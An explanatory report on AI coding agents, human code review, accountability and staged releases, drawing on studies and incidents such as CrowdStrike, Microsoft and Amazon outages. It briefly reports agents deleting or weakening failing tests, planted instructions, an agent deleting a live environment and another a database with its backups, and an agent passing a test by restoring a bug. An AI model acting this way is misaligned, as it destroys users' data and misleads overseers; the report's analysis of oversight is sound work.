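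The team built imitations of outside services that its software uses, including Slack, Jira and Google Drive. These let it run thousands of scenarios an hour and try failures that would be dangerous on the real services. Evidence from elsewhere supports this part of the approach well. Cheating fell almost to zero when Zhong and colleagues withheld the tests from agents. Also, a person reading a patch can't try thousands of cases.

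However, scenarios have the same limits as tests. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean runs would put the failure rate below 0.1 percent, but only for the situations the team drew the scenarios from. If no scenario involves 12 items, Patch A passes them all. An average can also hide a rare but serious fault. If one run in 1,000 tries a wrong password while the password server is down, the faulty login check lowers satisfaction by only 0.1 percentage points. The imitations may also be inaccurate, so software that works with an imitation of Slack may fail with the real one.

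McCarthy doesn't report how often faults appear after release, so outsiders can't compare his team's results with those of teams that review their code. An easy way to find out would be to keep merging without approval and have a person read a random sample afterwards, but the team's charter forbids that too.

OWASP, by contrast, wants a developer to understand and approve every AI-generated change before merging, and it does not accept an AI judge's approval as a substitute. Its reasons include the risks of planted instructions and agents that delete or weaken failing tests. OWASP goes too far when it concludes that passing tests give no independent assurance if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests. A fail-to-pass test that takes its expected result from the customer's complaint is useful evidence, whoever wrote it. But OWASP's main argument is that a tool can't take responsibility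 for a change.

Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, voted on AI-assisted contributions in August 2026. A proposed ban needed three votes in favour for every vote against, and it lost by 144 to 257. Its supporters had argued that reviewing such contributions exhausts volunteers, and that newcomers who rely on a model never learn enough to replace them. The winning text neither endorses nor forbids the tools. Under it, Debian expects contributors to understand, review and test a model's output before submitting it, but only encourages them to disclose that they used a model. A rival proposal with a stronger call for disclosure lost to the winning text by 148 votes to 203.

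Newman and colleagues write that OWASP and Debian both require human review of all pull requests. That is accurate for OWASP but too strong for Debian. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) states an expectation about the person who submits the work, which doesn't guarantee that anyone else will read it. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* adds that the project created no new check and relies on its existing review. Debian does ask people who plan automated changes to many packages to seek agreement first, and to put someone in charge who is accountable for the results.

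People at StrongDM still choose the specifications and scenarios, which is the fourth form of supervision applied to every kind of change. That seems reasonable for the comment and perhaps for the library update, where a reader adds little. For the login check, this approach relies on someone having thought of the dangerous case in advance. A reviewer has another chance to think of it when reading the code that lets a customer in without an answer. Without published fault rates, the case for giving up that chance in security software is weak.

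### Who answers for a bad fix

Suppose the shop merges the faulty login patch and strangers get into customers' accounts. In his interview, Oliveira answered a similar question about an AI patch that closes one security hole and opens another. He said that GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests, and that customers decide what to merge. This divides the work clearly but leaves open who would pay for the damage, which would depend on the contract and the law.

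Project policies assign responsibility more clearly. OWASP holds the developer who accepts and commits the code responsible, even if an agent wrote all of it. Debian holds contributors responsible for the quality and legality of the work they submit. These rules determine who must answer to colleagues and fix the fault. They don't provide for compensation to users, and free-software licences usually exclude any warranty.

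Both policies also assume that some person accepted the patch. When a pipeline merges patches automatically and people only audit a sample, nobody has accepted the patch that failed. Whoever allowed that kind of change to merge unread is the natural person to answer for it. A team should record that decision and the evidence behind it, such as the number of audits that found no problems, just as it records individual approvals.

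OWASP recommends recording who approved each patch and which tool and model version produced it. Google's AI Threat Defense records the model and the time. That helps an engineer find other patches by a model that has proved unreliable, but a company also needs the name of a person who can explain why it accepted the fix.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's rules overturn the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is not ready for this. For products sold in the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act partly answers the question of who is responsible. It makes the manufacturer, meaning whoever markets a product under their own name, responsible for dealing with its security flaws, even if someone else developed it. A company that sold software with the faulty login check would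 therefore still have to answer to regulators, whichever agent wrote the patch and whether or not an employee had read it.

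## What happens to human review as patches multiply

A team that wants a person to approve every patch needs enough reviewers to keep up with submissions. Suppose ten reviewers each check 6 patches a day, 60 in all, and agents start submitting 90. If the reviewers take as much care as before, the backlog grows by 30 patches a day. After 20 working days it reaches 600, which is ten days' work for the whole team even if the agents stop submitting. To avoid a backlog, the reviewers can spend a third less time on each patch or let 30 patches a day through unread.

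How quickly reviewers find faults determines which option lets fewer through. Suppose 9 of the 90 patches are wrong, and a review at the old pace catches half of the wrong patches it covers. Reviewing a random 60 at the old pace covers 6 wrong patches and catches 3. Reading all 90 faster also catches 3 if the chance of finding a fault falls in proportion to the time spent. It catches more than 3 if reviewers find most faults in the first few minutes, and fewer if the faults take sustained thought to find, as the 12-item case in Patch A might. If the team could pick out the 60 riskiest patches, and those included 8 of the wrong ones, it would catch 4. Reviewing all 90 at the old pace would catch 4 or 5.

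### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Engineers could use AI coding tools without limit. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

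The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the rise | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
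| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People wrote more comments in total, although they commented on a smaller share of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 at the end of the period. By a rough calculation, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. A reviewer can read a sound patch carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't measure how many approvals were a formality.

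Human review does not appear to have become faster, judging by waiting times. Before the rise, nine in ten pull requests with written human comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the equivalent time peaked near 66 hours and then fell. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass human reviewers. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some pull requests automatically after an AI review.

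### What a flat revert rate can show

The company's rough measures of quality barely moved. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging an AI-authored pull request than after merging other work. But they were also about five points more likely to open a new feature, so they were probably busier overall.

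This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, a flat revert rate at three times the volume still means people have to undo about three times as many changes. A revert also requires someone to notice the fault, so a silent fault like Patch A's might never lead to a revert. The measure of later fixes counts only fixes made by the same author within, at most, two weeks.

He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer 2.6-fold by April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests of all kinds. They had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they can't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. In open-source projects, *Who Finishes the Job?* found that merged agent pull requests were more likely than human ones to need a later fix.

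Even if quality did hold steady, the study can't show why, because AI review spread as human review declined. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the lost human reviews may never have caught much.

### What reviewers report

Newman and colleagues, three of whom work at Microsoft, also asked developers how their own reviewing had changed. Of those who answered, 71 percent agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. Fifty-six percent agreed that they put more effort into checking that a pull request addresses the right problem, and 15 percent disagreed.

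The interviews suggest two reasons for the shift. AI tools can remove small errors before a person sees the code, which leaves more time for larger questions. Reviewers with too many pull requests may also have time only for the larger questions. The shift would help with the shop's empty list, where someone has to decide whether customers should see a page. But it could make Patch A harder to catch, because its design is fine and the error is in one line of arithmetic.

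Many respondents also described a heavier burden since their colleagues began writing code with AI:

| Change | More or agree | Less or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with reviews has become more difficult | 56% | 22% |
| Pull requests are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Reviews are less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Review is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| Code is subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |

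Some of the pressure on reviewers comes from patch authors. One interviewee said that colleagues in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review".

Using AI to review code doesn't seem to solve the problem. In the survey, 82 percent of respondents had used AI in their own reviews, and most thought it improved the quality (78 percent) and speed (68 percent) of their work. Yet none of the four measures of AI use was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI reported slightly more difficulty, probably because those with heavy loads are more likely to try it. A survey like this can't rule out that they would have been even further behind without it.

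Checking a machine's comments also takes time. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied an AI review tool in industry and found that developers closed 26.2 percent of its comments without acting on them. Pull requests also took longer to close on average, according to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), though some of that extra time may have gone into fixing real problems.

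### Review in open-source projects

Comments have also become sparser in public code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined 2,135 repositories that belonged to AI developers or held larger organisations' AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters ending in June 2026. By then, at least 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI use, and the true share is probably higher.

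Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of merged pull requests without traces of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave each contributor equal weight. The difference therefore comes from a few prolific contributors and may not be due to AI use itself.

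The rate was much lower for 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, usually with automation. People reviewed fewer than 30 percent of these accounts' pull requests, or about 40 percent counting only repositories that were active throughout. Even in early 2024, the rate for such accounts was only about 50 percent, so coding agents can't fully explain the low rate.

By June 2026, human comments per 1,000 changed lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early 2024 level on pull requests with traces of AI, and to 46 percent on the rest. The median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code (183 percent more). If reviewers had written the same number of comments on three times the code, the rate would have fallen to about a third. Much of the decline may therefore come from the growth in code, with reviewers writing about as much as before.

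*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that human review of ag"pull requests" became more common in its sample of open-source projects. More than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, close to the figure for human work. However, for 40.1 percent of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. By comparison, 21.5 percent of human pull requests had no independent reviewer. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less otherwise. A developer who misread a customer's complaint before giving it to the agent could easily accept a patch based on the same misreading.

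A project can also review more patches while checking each one less. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, through 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. They split each person's reviews chronologically into ten equal groups. From the first group to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9 percent to 42.4 percent, while inline comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general.

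Yu, Jia and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, since the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But the same would happen if the agents had improved, because reviewers have less to say about a good patch. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which fits a growing backlog but doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

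### Whether reviewers catch wrong patches

People who have enough time can find faults that automatic checks miss. The maintainers in METR's study and the student reviewers in the study by Wang, Basque and colleagues rejected many patches that had passed automatic checks. But these reviewers were taking part in studies whose purpose was careful assessment. They didn't have a growing queue of routine patches or a favorable AI review of the code.

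Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little checking. In code review, it can lead a person to approve a wrong patch because an AI judge accepted it, or to look only where the judge found problems. One developer told Cihan and colleagues that reviewers might assume "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it."

An experiment with 29 developers supports the second worry. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had some developers review programs unaided and gave others a ChatGPT review to start from, whose comments they could discard, reword or add to. The unaided reviewers commented on widely varying parts of the code, while those given a review concentrated on the places it had already marked.

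Yang and colleagues report that the AI reviews helped people find more minor problems but no more serious ones, and did not save time or make reviewers more confident. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) calls the AI review counterproductive as a starting point because it led people to overlook problems elsewhere. That seems a little strong if reviewers also found more minor problems. The experiment was small and used a 2024 model, and a better AI reviewer might direct people to serious faults.

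Suppose an AI judge comments that Patch A has vague variable names and a missing comment. A reviewer who starts from these points will probably look at the names and the comment, and may never test the patch with 12 items. The reviewer then adds little as a second check. To avoid this, a team could have the reviewer write down a first opinion before opening the AI review. This takes more time because the reviewer can't use the AI review to decide where to begin.

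Bad comments can also lead patch authors to introduce faults. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described AI comments that sounded sensible but were wrong, and said that authors changed working code in response.

Accountability may make reviewers more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. This is a reason to record who approved each patch, besides knowing whom to ask when it fails. But the experiment long predates coding agents, and a reviewer who feels accountable for 90 patches a day still needs time to read them.

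### Skill and familiarity with the code

Reviewers learn a program partly by reading changes to it. If they read fewer changes, or write less code themselves, they may become worse at judging the next patch. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers who were learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they weren't significantly faster. Reviewers need these skills. But the experiments tested people learning something new, so they don't show that experienced maintainers lose skills they already have.

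In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62 percent of respondents agreed that reviews felt less like a chance to mentor the author, and 19 percent disagreed. Half said review had become less useful for learning new ways to write code, while 28 percent disagreed. But respondents were nearly evenly split on whether review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the codebase. One interviewee didn't want an agent to take over his reviews completely because they were his main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

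Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly, through comprehension audits at companies developing the most advanced AI models. Independent experts choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who may not use AI to answer. If nobody can explain an important part, the company must stop developing or releasing anything that depends on it until someone can. If a quarter of all pieces of work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

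Nobody has tried these audits at a leading AI company, and they would take too much work to run on every patch to a shop's software. But a reviewer could do a smaller version before approving Patch A by asking its author to explain, without an agent's help, what happens when the last page is only partly full. An author who understands the function should notice that the patch leaves out the last two of 12 items.

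### Volunteers with a fixed number of hours

A company can move paid staff from writing code to reviewing it, but a volunteer maintainer often has only a few free hours a week. Suppose a maintainer works on a project for four hours a week and needs 15 minutes to assess each report or patch, which is enough time for 16. If 16 arrive and half are useful, the project gets eight useful contributions. Suppose AI tools then raise the number of submissions to 80, of which 12 are useful. There are more good contributions than before, but a maintainer who picks 16 submissions at random will find only two or three of them on average.

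The people who send these submissions do little of the work of reviewing them. A model can write a patch or a detailed report in minutes, and a confident report of a flaw that doesn't exist may take longer to disprove than a plainly bad one. *3100 Opinions* records the worry that low-quality AI contributions will overwhelm open-source maintainers, though it doesn't measure how common this is. Supporters of Debian's failed ban on AI-assisted contributions made a similar argument about exhausted volunteers. There is some evidence that the extra work falls on a few people. In a study by Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), cited by He and colleagues, AI-assisted output concentrated maintenance on a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers.

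Projects can limit maintainers' review work by making contributors do more before a maintainer reads anything, as Debian does for automated changes to many packages. GitHub's approval step for first-time contributors' builds protects the project's machines but gives maintainers another decision to make. A project could also require a reproduction test with every reported fault and run it automatically. That would discard some false reports with little effort, but also some true ones from users who can't write a test.

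### Remedies and the evidence for them

Newman and colleagues asked developers which remedies they had used or seen used, and which two had helped most. The table shows some of their answers.

| Remedy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their work before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the intent and decisions behind a change | 36% | 26% |
| Teams write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
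| Authors request review only when a change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| Teams block changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| Teams assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |

Respondents could choose only remedies they knew, which gives the common ones an advantage. Among respondents who knew the remedy in question, about 66 percent chose review before submission, about 61 percent chose a size limit, and only about 35 percent chose more people or hours. Size limits therefore look much better than their place in the table suggests. The survey recorded opinions about what helped and didn't measure whether any remedy led reviewers to catch more faults.

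Extra changes caused more than a third of the definite errors that Wang, Pradel and Liu found, which is a good reason to keep patches small. A size limit that forces agents to remove unrelated edits addresses this source of errors and leaves the reviewer with less to read. Splitting one necessary change into three patches doesn't have the same benefit, because someone still has to read all three and understand how they fit together.

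Checks before submission can save reviewers from reading a patch that its author is about to replace. If these checks rejected 30 of the 90 daily patches in the earlier example, the reviewers could handle the rest at their former pace. But whether the checks reduce faults depends on which 30 patches they reject. A check by the model that wrote the patch also can't replace an independent reviewer.

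Focusing review on risky patches looks most promising in the arithmetic, but reviewers need a way to recognise those patches, and *Who Finishes the Job?* found little to distinguish them at the time of merging. Some familiar signs have also become less useful. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees used to read dependable colleagues' work less rigorously, but now reviews every pull request as closely as an intern's. Teams can judge how much harm a patch could do more easily than whether it is wrong. For example, they can know that a mistake in the login check would be serious without being able to predict one. Tools that highlight risky lines may also draw attention away from other lines, as the AI reviews did in the experiment.

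A limit on submissions is the only one of these remedies that guarantees each patch as much reading time as before. If agents may send the ten reviewers only 60 patches a day, the other 30 wait outside the queue, and someone has to choose which faults to fix first. Some faults then stay in the software longer, so urgent security patches need an exception. Requiring each reviewer to approve a certain number of patches would instead encourage them to read less, since that is the easiest way to meet the quota.

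Yu, Jia and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many agent pull requests, and checking long runs of approvals by the same person. Rotation conflicts with another remedy that developers find useful, reviewing a smaller part of the code and knowing it well. Long runs of approvals are also weak evidence of careless review when most patches are good. If 98 percent of patches are correct, even a perfect reviewer has about a 67 percent chance of approving 20 in a row.

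A more direct test is to plant patches known to be wrong, such as Patch A, and count how many the reviewers reject. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Chan and colleagues for testing the systems that oversee AI research. The team must make sure a planted patch can never be merged, and the reviewers should know that such tests take place. Thirty planted patches are enough for a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 15 of them, the true detection rate for patches of that kind probably lies between 33 and 67 percent.

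## Releasing a fix in stages and withdrawing it

Some wrong patches will get past the tests, the AI judges and the reviewers, so a team also needs to limit the damage they can do after the merge. In a staged release, the team gives a change to a small share of its machines or users first, then to more if no problems appear. If something goes wrong, the release software rolls the change back.

### One release, step by step

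Suppose the shop has grown to 100 servers that evenly split a million requests an hour. About 10 in every 10,000 requests fail for ordinary reasons, such as a lost connection.

The release software first installs a newly merged patch on one server. It also restarts an unchanged server for comparison, because traffic varies from hour to hour and any server may run slowly just after a restart. For an hour it tracks failed requests, crashes, response times, memory use and completed orders on both servers, and it stops the release if any signal crosses its limit.

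The team has to allow for chance when it sets the limit for failed requests. Each server should have about 10 failures in the hour, and the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √(10 + 10), or about 4.5. If the team sets the limit at three standard deviations, the release stops when the patched server has at least 14 more failures than the unchanged one. A sound patch would reach that limit about once in 700 comparisons.

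If a signal reaches its limit, the software sends traffic back to the old version, which it has kept ready, and alerts an engineer. Otherwise, it widens the release to 10 servers, then 50, then all 100. At 10 and 50 servers, it again spends an hour comparing the patched servers with an equal number of unchanged ones.

| Servers with the patch | Requests per group | Usual failures | Extra failures that stop the release | Chance of stopping a fault in 1 of 1,000 requests | Chance of stopping a fault in 1 of 10,000 requests |
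|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 | 14 | 26% | under 1% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 100 | 43 | over 99% | 1% |
| 50 | 500,000 | 500 | 95 | over 99% | 8% |

The first stage is mainly useful against severe faults. A patch that breaks one request in ten would reach the limit on a single server in about a minute, after about 15 failures. If the patch were running on all 100 servers, it would break about 1,700 requests in the same minute.

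### Seeing a rare fault and noticing it

If a patch causes a fault in one request in 10,000, it must handle about 30,000 requests for a 95 percent chance that the fault appears at least once, by the rule of three. A server that handles 10,000 requests an hour would reach that number in three hours. A small shop with 1,000 requests a day would need a month, even if every customer used the patched version.

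The fault may appear without anyone noticing it, because among 30,000 requests about 30 fail anyway and the fault adds about three. Under the stopping rule above, a 95 percent chance of detecting the fault requires about 4.4 million requests in each group, or almost nine hours with the patch on 50 servers. One occurrence can be enough to reveal the fault if it produces an unfamiliar error message, so release software should group failures by message as well as count them.

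All this assumes that the fault is as common during the release as it will be later. That was not true of the fix that led to Microsoft's email outage of November 12, 2026. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage*, the company released the fix in July to gateway servers, which pass users' requests on to services such as email. The release took several weeks, and the fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But under certain heavy loads it could make servers freeze, especially newer ones with more processor cores. Microsoft's load tests had used different traffic and mostly weaker machines.

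About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Microsoft's Teams service moved to the same gateway. Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was already out of service for another reason when the busiest hours in the United States began. As servers froze, Microsoft's systems sent their requests to the remaining ones and overloaded those too. More than 80 percent were unresponsive in less than two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. A load test on the newer machines might have revealed this fault, which the millions of requests under light traffic in July could not have done.

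Patch A in the shop would pass every stage, however long the team waited, because hiding products doesn't cause failed requests. Sales of the few hidden products would fall, but the drop would be easy to miss among ordinary changes in demand.

Comparing the two versions' answers would work much better. With five items to a page, about one list in five fills its last page exactly. Patch B changes the page count for only those lists, while Patch A changes it for every list. An engineer who expected the fix to affect a fifth of lists would see at once that something was wrong with Patch A, even without knowing the right page count for 12 items. The shop could also check that every item in stock appears on some page.

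### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update without rolling it out in stages. The update made more than 8 million Windows machines crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The company explained the cause in its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

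CrowdStrike's customers run a program called a sensor, which watches their computers for attacks. The company regularly sends it files of detection rules, which are data rather than program code. The definition of one type of rule listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. For months this did no harm, because every rule of that type had a wildcard for the 21st input. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing input. The 12 automated test cases also used wildcards for that input.

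One rule in CrowdStrike's July update checked the twenty-first input for a particular value. An automated validator approved the rule because the definition it used specified 21 inputs. The sensor's list had no twenty-first value, so the sensor read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. In an earlier account, CrowdStrike gave "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" as one reason for releasing the update.

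The validator checked the new rule against a faulty definition, so running it again would have given the same wrong result. Loading the rule into a real sensor would probably have exposed the fault. Releasing it first to a few thousand machines would have exposed it too, because the crash came the next time Windows reported the kind of activity the rule covered. CrowdStrike has since added tests for each new rule and now releases rules to one group of machines at a time, with a waiting period between groups. Customers can also choose when and where they receive these updates. Engineers wrote the rules, not a coding agent, but a pipeline that releases whatever its AI judge accepts could fail in the same way.

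Releasing a fix in stages protects users only if the release software follows the stages. In 2020 Microsoft normally sent changes to its login service through five stages, called rings, over several days, starting with one that held no customer data. A fault in the release software sent one update to all five rings at once. According to TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*, Microsoft attempted an automatic rollback within minutes, but the same fault had corrupted the release records, so engineers had to restore the old version by hand.

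### When the old version is not enough

Rollback restores code. It does not restore whatever the code has changed in the meantime.

Suppose a patch to the shop converts all stored prices from pounds to pence. If the team then restores the old code, a £12 item will cost £1,200. Restoring the database from a backup would correct the prices but lose every order since the backup. A safer method is to first release code that can read both formats, and convert the data only after that code has proved reliable.

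A device that no longer starts can't download the old version of its software. CrowdStrike's sensor loads early when Windows starts, so after a faulty update, many machines crashed again before they could receive a corrected file. About 99 percent of the sensors were back online ten days after the update. A server in a data centre is easier to reach, but a maker of phones or medical devices should keep a copy of the old software on each device and have the device start from that copy after repeated crashes.

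Rollback also cannot make a leaked secret private again. If the faulty login patch lets strangers into customers' accounts, withdrawing it stops new break-ins, but the shop still has to end open sessions, replace exposed passwords and tell the customers.

Withdrawing a security fix reopens the flaw, and by then attackers may have studied the fix. If customers named Christopher complained about Patch E for the label printer, an automatic rollback would let the 100-byte attack work again. The shop would do better to keep Patch E or switch off gift labels until Patch D is ready. A team should therefore decide before each security release what it will do instead of rolling back.

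Age can also make a change harder to reverse. By November, Microsoft's normal tools could not quickly reverse the change from July, so engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier behaviour. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* lists five steps for each server: take it out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to service. The outage lasted almost 24 hours.

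### What is known about Amazon's outages

The best-known outages that the press has linked to AI-assisted changes happened at Amazon, and the company disputes much of the coverage.

In December 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in a tool that shows customers what they are spending. The Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to the report, which Reuters summarised, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that any tool or manual action could have had the same result. The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions. AWS told The Stack that Kiro asks for permission by default, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

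These accounts are compatible. An agent may have deleted the environment, and been able to do so only because someone had given it the necessary access. In its statement, Amazon rejected the newspaper's conclusion about the cause but did not address whether Kiro deleted the environment. The Financial Times also reported a second outage. Amazon denied that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

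The second dispute concerns Amazon's retail site in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of four severe incidents in a week, one of which prevented shoppers from making payments for six hours. An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting where staff were to discuss them. The newspaper had seen both versions.

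Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless calls the cause unrelated to AI, because its systems let a user's error spread further than it should have. That explanation is narrow, since the bad advice, the engineer's decision and the lack of a limit on the error's spread all contributed. A staged release could have reduced the harm whichever came first.

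Accounts of the new approval rules conflict too. Fortune (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers needed two reviews for changes to about 335 critical systems. That report and Amazon's denial could both be accurate, because a rule covering all changes to those systems would not be specific to AI tools. Amazon itself announced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after the December outage, so that measure is not in dispute.

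### The outages of November 2026

In November, several American organisations, including Microsoft, three large banks, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), had outages within days of each other. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays a Washington Sun report that bank executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on rushed patches for flaws that AI models had found. That report relies on three unnamed sources. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, gives firmer support for part of this account. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told her that badly applied patches caused the bank outages and the failure of an internal NSA system.

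Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, had spoken to experts at JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, according to WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026). He said there was no evidence that AI was involved in the grounding of all US flights that Friday. Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause of its own outage.

There is fair evidence that AI contributed to some of these outages by finding more flaws than staff could safely patch, but there is no proof in these accounts that an agent wrote or approved a patch that failed. This distinction affects the remedy, because a better coding agent would not help a bank that installs too many sound patches at once without testing how they work together.

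Broader figures don't settle how often AI-written changes cause outages. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey in which four in five organisations had suffered outages caused by AI code. But an organisation that merges thousands of such changes may well have one outage even if its fault rate is low. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) cites an analysis of about 22,000 developers by the company Faros AI, in which incidents per pull request rose 242.7 percent on teams that used AI heavily. Larger pull requests could account for some of that increase, and He and colleagues found that the revert rate stayed flat at the company they studied.

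Automation that uses no language model can also fail. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, points out that a timing fault in software that automatically managed network addresses caused the large AWS outage of October 2025.

### Dependency updates that merge themselves

Many projects let a bot propose each new version of an outside library and merge it if the tests pass. This keeps known flaws from lingering, but a project's tests are written for its own code. For example, a shop's test that checks whether an order has a date may still pass when version 4.3 of the date library swaps the day and the month.

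CrowdStrike's update shows how much harm a supplier's change can do when it reaches every customer at once. Customers had no chance to try the new rules on a few machines first. The number of fixes has also grown. Stanciuc cites a Wall Street Journal count of about 1,400 flaws fixed in Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If each fix had a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something a customer relied on, the chance of at least one breakage would rise from 16 to 75 percent. The rate is invented, and no customer uses every Microsoft product, but the risk grows with the number of fixes even if each fix is as reliable as before.

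A team can reduce this risk by merging updates one at a time, so that it knows which one to withdraw, and by recording the exact version of every library, so that it can restore the previous set. It can also wait a week or two before installing a routine update. Other users then serve as the first stage of the release, though this fails if everyone waits. Delaying a security update leaves a known flaw open, so it is usually better to install it immediately on a few machines and then quickly extend it to the rest.

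### Agents that watch a release

Release software can apply a numerical limit without a language model. An agent is more useful for working out why a signal has changed. It can read the new error messages, compare them with the lines the patch changed, and check whether another release or a network failure better explains the errors. It can then propose a rollback to the engineer on duty or, with permission, start one.

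Bad releases are rare, so an agent that seems accurate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 releases are bad, and the agent rolls back 80 percent of the bad ones and 5 percent of the good ones. It will withdraw 16 bad releases and 49 good ones. That may be acceptable for an ordinary patch if a false alarm delays it by half an hour, but not for a fix to a flaw that attackers are already using. Before giving the agent any permission to act, a team can measure both rates by having it record what it would have done while engineers make the decisions. The test should include past releases with faults like Patch A's, or the agent will look better than it is.

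It seems reasonable to let an agent pause any release on its own and roll back any release that a person has marked as safe to reverse. A person should have to approve deleting data, withdrawing a security fix, raising a limit, or widening a release that has reached its limit. Woodruff describes an agent that deleted a start-up's live database and all its backups in April 2026. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene, so the restriction has to be in the agent's permissions rather than its instructions. Even routine automatic remedies can do harm, as Microsoft's did when they moved traffic from frozen servers to healthy ones.

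Another danger is that an agent repairing its own bad patch may restore the original bug. Suppose the shop has released Patch A, and a customer complains that a list of 12 products shows only 10. The agent writes a test that requires 3 pages for 12 items. The quickest way to pass it is to return `items // size + 1`, which is the original faulty code. The blank page reappears, another customer complains, and the agent may write Patch A again.

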